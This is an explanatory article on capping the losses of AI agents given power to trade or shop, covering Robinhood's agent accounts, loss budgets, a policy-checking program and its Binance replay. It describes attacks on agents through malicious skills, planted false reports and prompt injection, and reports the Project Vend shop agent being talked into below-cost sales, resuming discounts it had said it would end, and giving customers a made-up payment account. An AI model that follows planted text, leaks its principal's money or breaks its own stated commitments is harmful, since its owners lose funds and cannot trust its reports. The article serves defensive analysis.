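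A principal usually can't impose a hold on a stranger's exchange account, but a company that pays its suppliers 30 days after delivery already has a hold on their payments. If its purchasing agent orders $50,000 worth of parts and the boxes contain scrap, the company has a month to find out and refuse to pay. Honest suppliers also have to wait a month for their money, and some will raise their prices to compensate.

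A hold helps only if somebody notices the theft before it ends, so a three-day hold recovers nothing if the principal discovers the theft on the fourth day. In the dHEDGE attack, a hold would have had to cover the manager's own markets, which the manager could empty immediately.

Exchanges also cancel some trades after they execute, but usually only extreme ones. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Exchanges later cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, Bloomberg Law reports, but only those at prices at least 60% away from the reference price, so a sale at half the reference price still stood. A thief who knew that such a threshold would apply could avoid cancellation by keeping prices within it.

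### Combining the limits

The principal's final loss is at most

loss before detection + loss until the agent is stopped − money recovered.

The trading limits determine how quickly an agent can lose money, but the total also depends on how long the agent keeps trading. Suppose an account holds A, its price band allows a loss of s per trade, and the agent can trade at most C a day. There is also a loss budget of B, which refills over seven days like Enzyme's. If d days pass between the first bad trade and the moment somebody stops the agent, the loss before any recovery is at most the smallest of

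A, sCd and B + Bd/7.

For example, a principal might give an agent a separate account with $200,000. The price band is 2% and the daily cap is $500,000. The loss budget is $7,000, of which $1,000 becomes available again each day. The agent can trade more than $200,000 a day because it can buy and sell repeatedly with the same money. The principal notices a theft after three days and needs another day to stop the agent.

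| Limits in use | Loss before detection | Loss until the agent is stopped | Most the agent can lose |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Separate account | $200,000 | None left to lose | $200,000 |
| Account and price band | Almost $200,000 | Almost none left to lose | Almost $200,000 |
| Account, band and daily cap | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| All of these and the loss budget | $10,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

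The price band does very little unless the principal also adds a cap. Without one, 228 trades at the limit would lose 99% of the account's value, and a program could make them all on the first day.

If bystanders took a fifth of the $11,000, a colluder would have $8,800. If an exchange froze half of that and returned it, the principal's loss would fall to $6,600. But a cautious principal should subtract only money that is sure to come back, and often none is.

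Once a loss budget is in place, faster detection reduces losses only modestly. If the principal noticed after one day instead of three, the most the agent could lose would fall from $11,000 to $9,000, because the agent can lose $7,000 on the first day. A thief who goes unnoticed for ten weeks, however, can take $77,000.

An alarm that goes off when the budget runs out would catch a thief who takes the whole $7,000 on the first day, but not one who takes $900 a day and never exhausts the budget. To catch the slower thief, the principal needs to look at average prices over many trades, because each trade can stay within the range that a price test accepts.

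All these figures hold only if the reference price is right. If it is too high, an agent can overpay without using any of the budget. Of the four limits, only the separate account works without a reference price or a record of past trades, which is a good reason to keep it small even when the others look sufficient.

### What false stops cost

Tighter limits also stop more honest trades. Enzyme's app allows up to 3% slippage by default, and Enzyme's *Risks* warns that a lower setting may cause transactions to fail. Firdani expects honest trades to fail when thin trading or a sudden price movement pushes a market's price away from its reference price.

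When a purchase fails, the agent may miss only a small bargain, but a loss budget can stop it from trading when it most needs to. Suppose the agent in the example uses up its $7,000 in one morning through honest trades that go badly. The market then falls by 6% before a person can review the account. If the agent holds $200,000 in assets, the delay costs $12,000, which is more than a thief could have taken in four days.

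After the budget runs out, the principal could still let the agent make trades that reduce its risk, such as selling a falling coin at close to the reference price. The principal could also use what brokers call a soft block, which holds an order until a person approves it. FINRA recommends that staff write down why they released each order and that a supervisor review their reasons. Soft blocks work well for a few large trades a day, but a person who has to approve hundreds of orders may stop reading them carefully.

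The principal can decide whether a tighter limit is worthwhile by comparing the theft it would prevent with the cost of the false stops it would add. Cutting the budget in the example to $3,500 would halve the most a thief could take, from $11,000 to $5,500. If the cut also caused one more false stop a month, at an average cost of $1,000, the added stops would cost $12,000 a year. The tighter budget would pay for itself only if the principal expected more than two such thefts a year.

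## AI agents with permission to trade or buy

People have used trading programs for decades, but most of those programs followed fixed rules. An AI agent acts on a plain-language request and whatever it reads while carrying out that request, so an attacker can try to cause a bad trade with persuasive text instead of stealing a key.

### What Robinhood's agents can do

On May 27, 2026, Robinhood, an American broker for individual investors, began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts (Robinhood, 2026). The customer opens a separate account for the agent and moves money into it. The agent can trade with that money but can't touch the rest of the customer's portfolio. At first it could trade only shares, but Robinhood planned to add options, crypto and futures.

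The agent can read much more than it can trade. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can see all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including their numbers, balances and order histories. Robinhood has since added other data, such as company earnings and tax lots, The Information reports. This access could help a thief even if the agent can't move the money in those accounts. A thief who tricked the agent into revealing its order history would know what it usually buys, when and how much, and could place an overpriced offer in advance.

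The overview describes how an agent places orders but mentions no way for it to send money out. This setup combines a trade-only permission with a separate account, and the separate account is what limits the loss.

By September 29, more than 150,000 customers had opened these accounts, according to Robinhood (2026). Their agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or roughly 200 times per customer. Most of these uses were presumably requests for data, not orders. A month later, chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors that the accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about $1,700 per customer, or less if many more had joined by then.

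In September, Robinhood also announced agents that run inside its own app. Customers approve each of these agents' trades by default, but can turn approval off. An outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Approval for outside agents therefore seems to depend partly on the agent following its instructions. This protects poorly against prompt injection, because planted text that can make an agent buy a bad stock might also make it trade without asking.

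Robinhood sends a notification after each trade and lets customers disconnect an agent at any time. It also says its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve disputes. But its terms make the customer responsible for all losses from the agent's trades, and say that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents.

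### Agents that shop

Robinhood launched a credit card for agents on the same day. The customer gives the agent a virtual card with its own number and a spending limit that only the customer can change. The agent never receives the main card number. The customer can also choose to require approval for every purchase.

| | Outside trading agent | Trading agent in the app | Shopping agent |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
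| Most it can spend | Balance of a separate account | Balance of a separate account | Limit on a virtual card |
| Approval of each deal | Depends on the customer's instructions | On by default | Optional |
| Way to stop it | Disconnect the agent | Disconnect the agent | Delete the card |

Every purchase with the card sends money to someone else, so the card's permissions can't be described as "trade but not withdraw". A thief who controls the agent needs only a shop that accepts cards to take money, and can take up to the card's limit, say $500 a month, until the customer notices.

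Robinhood suggests that customers tell the agent what to buy and how much to pay. In one example, the agent buys a durable, five-star dog toy for no more than $30. The price limit is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the toy is worth what the agent pays. If a seller buys fake reviews for a toy worth $2 and charges $29, the agent can follow its instructions exactly and still lose $27 of the customer's money.

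Another example is an agent allowed to buy a pair of sneakers for less than $300. A seller could charge it $290 for a counterfeit pair worth $20, and the low price might even make the shoes look like a bargain. Trade-based money launderers also misstate the quality of goods to transfer value, but with an accomplice rather than an unsuspecting buyer. The customer will probably notice when the shoes arrive, but may find it harder to tell what a website domain or advertising was worth.

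### Bad trades without stolen passwords

The Japanese thieves had to break into accounts before using them to buy small-company shares, but an attacker may be able to get AI agents to make such purchases just by publishing something the agents will read.

One of Robinhood's sample instructions for customers asks the agent to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain" from news and industry reports. Such shares are often thinly traded. Someone could buy shares in one of these companies, publish a convincing report about its AI business and sell when the agents' orders push up the price.

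The report would only have to contain a false claim that the agent believes. It wouldn't need hidden commands, so this could work without prompt injection in the strict sense, and a filter that looks for instructions in web pages would find nothing. The agent would be doing what its owner had asked.

Data services can spread the same false story further. One add-on that Robinhood announced in September tracks "emerging narratives from social chatter" across thousands of American stocks. A fraudster with enough fake social media accounts could try to create such a narrative. The add-on's maker may filter out coordinated posts, but an agent that sees only the summary can't check the posts behind it.

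An add-on can also be malicious. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses online marketplaces for "skills", packages of instructions and code that teach an agent to do something new. A skill can change which tools an agent calls and what values it gives them, so installing one is much like installing a program from a stranger. The paper cites reports from early 2026 of malware in skills for OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on a user's computer. Some of these skills targeted crypto users and collected their passwords and keys.

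A malicious skill could take a customer's money without stealing a password. Its author could advertise that it finds the best price for a token, then have it send the order through a market the author controls, as a dishonest dHEDGE manager could have done. The skill might even find good prices for months before its author released an update that sent orders to that market. Robinhood chooses the companies that supply its add-ons, which should reduce this risk, but a customer who connects an outside agent may already have installed skills from anywhere.

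An agent can also make bad trades on its own. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, reviewed the public evidence up to the end of August 2026. They found real progress in prediction and text processing, but no general AI method shown to beat the market persistently after costs, in different conditions and with large sums. They also point out that being able to place orders doesn't show that an agent is safe or skilful.

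Customers can easily overestimate an agent when they test it on past events. Robinhood suggests checking how a strategy would have performed in the past before using it. Zhu and Cai warn that a language model may remember past events from its training data, so what looks like a successful forecast can be recall. If a model learned in training that a share soared in 2024, correctly predicting that rise is little evidence that it can predict next year's prices.

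An agent that trades too often leaks value to the people on the other side of its trades, whereas a wrong forecast mainly causes a market loss. Suppose the agent moves its whole balance into a different share every trading day and loses 0.1% to slippage each time. After 250 days, about 22% of the money has gone to those people (1 − 0.999^250), even though none of them needed to collude and no single trade would look unusual.

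### A shop that sold below cost

Customers can also talk an agent into a bad deal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found this in 2025 when it let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office. *Project Vend*, published that June, describes the first month of the experiment, which Anthropic set up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set the prices and answered messages from customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees.

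Customers persuaded the agent to hand out many discount codes, and it let people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a tungsten cube, and sold metal cubes at a loss after quoting prices without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

All of these losses came from actions the agent was allowed to take. A shopkeeper needs to set prices and may have good reasons to give a discount, but this agent gave employees 25% off even though nearly all its customers were employees. When an employee pointed this out, the agent correctly understood the argument and announced that it would end discount codes. It was offering them again within days, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the failure.

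The agent also missed a chance to make money when someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online. It only promised to keep the request in mind. A price limit might have stopped the sales below cost, but it couldn't have made the agent take that offer.

The employees knew they were dealing with an experiment, and some enjoyed testing it. Ordinary shoppers might not try as hard to exploit the agent, though a thief would have more reason to. We can't infer from the experiment how much a typical shop agent would lose, but it shows that a counterparty can extract value through friendly conversation alone.

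In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including records of what it had paid for its stock. It also required the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic considered such procedures among its most effective changes.

Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive to supervise the first, but this change worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund can give away as much as a discount, so counting only discounts would have made the supervisor look much stricter than it was.

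The supervisor was also a Claude model and probably shared much of the shopkeeper's tendency to please customers. A second reviewer adds much less protection if the same argument persuades both. Looking up an item's cost is a better check because a customer can't change the purchase record by persuasion.

### Checking the tool, the amount and the recipient

Many defences for AI agents control which tools an agent can use. Iyer and Babu's, for instance, can stop an agent from using the payment tool because of a planted email during an unrelated task. It can't help much once the principal has asked the agent to buy something, because the payment tool must then be available.

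A stricter system also examines the details of each request. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy headphones that normally cost $200. The system could make three further checks:

- **Amount:** the total is no more than $250.
- **Recipient:** the payment goes to a shop on the customer's allowlist.
- **Price:** an independent source lists the same headphones for about the same price.

An unknown shop that charges $200 and ships nothing would pass the first and third checks but fail the second. An approved shop that charges $245 would fail only the third. An approved shop that sends an empty box would pass all three, so someone still has to check what was delivered.

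The recipient check works only as well as the list of approved recipients. If the customer approves a large online marketplace, the agent may be able to buy from thousands of sellers there, including one that opened yesterday, so the system would have to check the seller as well as the website. The Project Vend agent needed a similar check for incoming payments, because for a while it told its customers to pay into an account it had made up.

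Robinhood's card limits the amount spent, and the customer can check the other details of a purchase by turning on approvals. Firdani's proposal for crypto swaps concentrates on price. In a design called Survivability-Aware Execution, Borjigin and colleagues try to combine more of these checks in a program between the agent and the exchange.

The program checks every order against a written policy with four parts. The first lists the actions, markets and accounts the agent may use. The second limits its position sizes, borrowing, number of orders and slippage. The third tightens those limits when the market becomes volatile or hard to trade in, and the fourth tightens them when the account has lost money. The limits also tighten if an order comes from a skill of doubtful origin or a security tool reports a possible prompt injection.

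The program can allow an order, block it or shrink it. In one example, an agent submits an order that would borrow enough to make its position five times its own money, use half its normal trading budget and accept up to 0.8% slippage. The market is extremely volatile, and the order comes from a skill with little history. The program removes the borrowing, cuts the share of the budget to 20%, lowers the slippage limit to 0.3% and makes the agent wait two minutes before it trades again.

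This is considerably better than a simple right to trade. Borjigin and colleagues recognise that a loose slippage limit can amount to permission to trade at any price. But their policy covers the market and the account, not the counterparty, which the agent may have no way to identify on an exchange.

### The replay on Binance data

Borjigin and colleagues tested the program on past Binance prices for bitcoin and ether perpetual futures from September to December 2025. They ran a trading agent through the three months in 15-minute steps, with simulated fees, slippage and borrowing. They added orders that broke the policy to the agent's normal ones, such as orders that were too large, came too quickly or used a forbidden market.

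The versions compared ranged from no limits at all to the full program. One used only fixed rules that trading firms have long applied, including a cap on borrowing and an automatic sale once losses reach a set level. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the account's value from a peak to a later low.

| Version | Maximum drawdown | Attacks that succeeded | Honest orders blocked |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
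| No limits | 46.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed rules | 11.8% | 88.5% | 1.1% |
| Limits that adjust to the market | 3.3% | 76.0% | 0% |
| Full program | 3.2% | 72.8% | 0% |

The program limited losses, reducing the maximum drawdown by 93%, but nearly three quarters of the attacks still got through in some form. Borjigin and colleagues explain that it usually caught plain violations, such as trading in a forbidden market. The attacks that succeeded mostly depended on timing or on market conditions close to the point where the limits change, and the program often shrank doubtful orders instead of blocking them.

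They also chose the program's settings to meet a fairly generous target of letting through at most 80% of the attacks and blocking at most 20% of honest orders. The full program blocked no honest orders, so there may be room to make it stricter. But an honest order that the program cuts to a fifth of its size may not count as blocked, so the program may still have affected honest trading.

Ordinary fixed rules achieved about 80% of the improvement in drawdown. The last step, from limits that adjust to the market to the full program, barely changed the drawdown. A principal who has no limits should therefore start with fixed rules before trying to measure how trustworthy each skill is.

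The agent's average return was negative both with and without the program. When an agent tends to lose money, making its trades smaller will reduce its losses even if the program can't tell a good trade from a bad one. The same limits on trade size would also have reduced a profitable agent's gains.

Two of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Even at the more favourable end of the estimate, the account lost an average of 0.0017% per 15-minute step with the full program. Over three months, or about 8,700 steps, it should have lost about 14%, which is impossible with a maximum drawdown of 3.2%. The researchers may have calculated the two figures on different bases, but the size of the improvement is uncertain until someone explains the difference.

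Three of the five researchers work at True Trading, a trading firm, and they have published the program as a skill that others can install. They have an interest in its success, although they reported that a high proportion of attacks succeeded and that fixed rules performed strongly. They also acknowledge that they tested only two assets over one period, against attackers who didn't adapt.

The choice of assets matters most for value leaks, because bitcoin and ether trade so heavily that a colluder would struggle to sell them to the agent at an inflated price. The simulator calculated slippage from the size of each order and didn't include a colluding trader. The replay is therefore useful evidence about reckless trading, but it didn't test the kind of theft that emptied the Viacoin victims' accounts.

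### Why the delegation gap misses a bad price

To measure the harm from giving an agent too much power, Borjigin and colleagues use what they call the delegation gap. They define it as the expected loss from actions that the agent can take but the principal didn't intend to allow:

DG = E[ℓ(a) × 1{a is outside the policy}].

Here ℓ(a) is the loss from an action a, and E is the average over the agent's actions. The last term equals 1 if the action breaks the written policy and 0 if it doesn't. The replay results give the loss from forbidden actions as a share of the sum of the absolute values of all gains and losses. This share fell from 0.65 without limits to 0.02 with the full program.

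A computer can apply this measure by checking whether an order broke a written rule, without guessing what the principal wanted, so two researchers with the same records will get the same answer. But the measure counts losses from orders that follow the policy as zero, however large they are.

Suppose the policy allows orders for up to $10,000 worth of coins at prices up to 1% above the reference price. A thief takes control of the agent and has it buy $10,000 worth of coins from an accomplice 50 times, paying 1% too much each time. Separately, the agent mistakenly buys $12,000 worth of coins at a fair price, and they fall by 2%.

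| Trades | Within the policy? | Loss | Counted in the delegation gap |
| :-- | :-- | --: | --: |
| 50 overpriced purchases from an accomplice | Yes | $5,000 | $0 |
| One purchase above the size limit | No | $240 | $240 |

The theft costs $5,000, more than 20 times as much as the $240 mistake, but only the mistake counts toward the gap. The gap is therefore less than 5% of the $5,240 in total losses. Someone who looked only at this percentage might conclude that the agent was almost completely under control.

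A principal could reduce the gap by weakening the policy. If the size limit rose to $15,000, the $12,000 purchase would be within the rules and the gap would fall to zero, but the losses would be the same. With no price limit, buying $1 coins for $10 each would also add nothing to the gap.

Adding a loss budget to the policy would help. If the agent could lose no more than $1,000 through bad prices, the first ten overpriced purchases would use up the budget. The other 40 would then break the policy, and if the system still let them through, $4,000 of the $5,000 would count toward the delegation gap. Borjigin and colleagues' design could include such a rule, since its limits can already depend on the account's losses. The gap would still exclude the first $1,000, so a principal should report the total value leak next to the delegation gap.

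### Speed and shared models

An AI agent can trade faster than its owner can react. If each trade loses 3% of the remaining balance, 23 trades halve the account, which could take less than a minute. With a two-minute wait between trades, as in Borjigin and colleagues' example, they would take 44 minutes, and the owner might see Robinhood's notifications in time to disconnect the agent.

That works only if the owner is awake. Robinhood plans to let customers set standing instructions, called Loops, that an agent can follow overnight, and to offer weekend trading in some shares. Fewer people trade at those hours, so prices are easier to move when the owner is least likely to be watching. The owner could limit the agent at night to smaller orders, or to selling what it already holds.

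Agents' reliance on the same models may be a bigger change than their speed. Human investors react differently to the same false report, but thousands of agents running on one model may react in much the same way. A fraudster's text that works on one agent may therefore work on many others. Robinhood offers its customers models from several companies, but it made one of OpenAI's free until the end of 2026, which will likely lead more customers to use that model.

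AI agents already control enough money to affect the share prices of small companies. In the Wilson Learning case, roughly $1 million of buying raised the share price by 31%. Robinhood's agentic accounts hold more than 250 times as much. If a false story persuaded agents to spend 0.4% of that money on one small stock, it could have a similar effect without anyone stealing a password.

Agents can also raise each other's trading costs by accident. If 100 agents place the same order at the same time, the square-root law suggests that they move the price about ten times as far as one would. Each agent then loses about ten times as much to price impact, so together they lose about 1,000 times as much as one agent trading alone. Each order might look small to its customer, but the broker could see them all arriving together, so it is in a much better position to slow them down.

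### What is easier with an AI agent

In some ways, an AI agent is easier to control than a human trader. A company can record every instruction, web page and price the agent received before it traded, whereas Delta couldn't see why Jon Ruggles placed an order. Borjigin and colleagues' program also records which rule it applied to each order and the state of the account at the time.

With such records, an investigator can replay an agent's decision under changed conditions, which is impossible with a person. If an agent bought a worthless coin after reading a suspicious web page, the investigator can run the agent again with and without that page. If it buys the coin in 90 of 100 runs with the page and in 2 of 100 without it, the page almost certainly caused the purchase. This wouldn't prove that the page's author meant to steal, but the principal would know what to block, and the investigator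 would have a reason to find out whether the author owned the coin.

The test requires the same model and a complete record, and the principal may not have either. When a customer connects an outside agent to Robinhood, the broker holds part of the record and the AI company holds part. The AI company may also have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. A principal who wants to run such tests should save the agent's inputs from the start and ask how long the AI company will keep the model available.

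Strict limits are also easier to impose on an AI agent than on a human trader, who might resent having to work with $2,000 at a time or wait two minutes between orders, and could leave for another employer. Checking an agent's orders also takes almost no time. In the Binance replay, the full program needed about a hundredth of a millisecond for each decision, so a principal can check every order automatically and have people review only the few that are large or unusual.

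The limits have to be enforced outside the agent. An instruction such as "never pay more than 2% above the market price" is only part of the model's input, and a cleverly written message may lead the model to make an exception. The Project Vend agent stopped offering discounts but resumed within days. If the checkout system had refused any sale below cost, customers could not have obtained one by persuading the agent.
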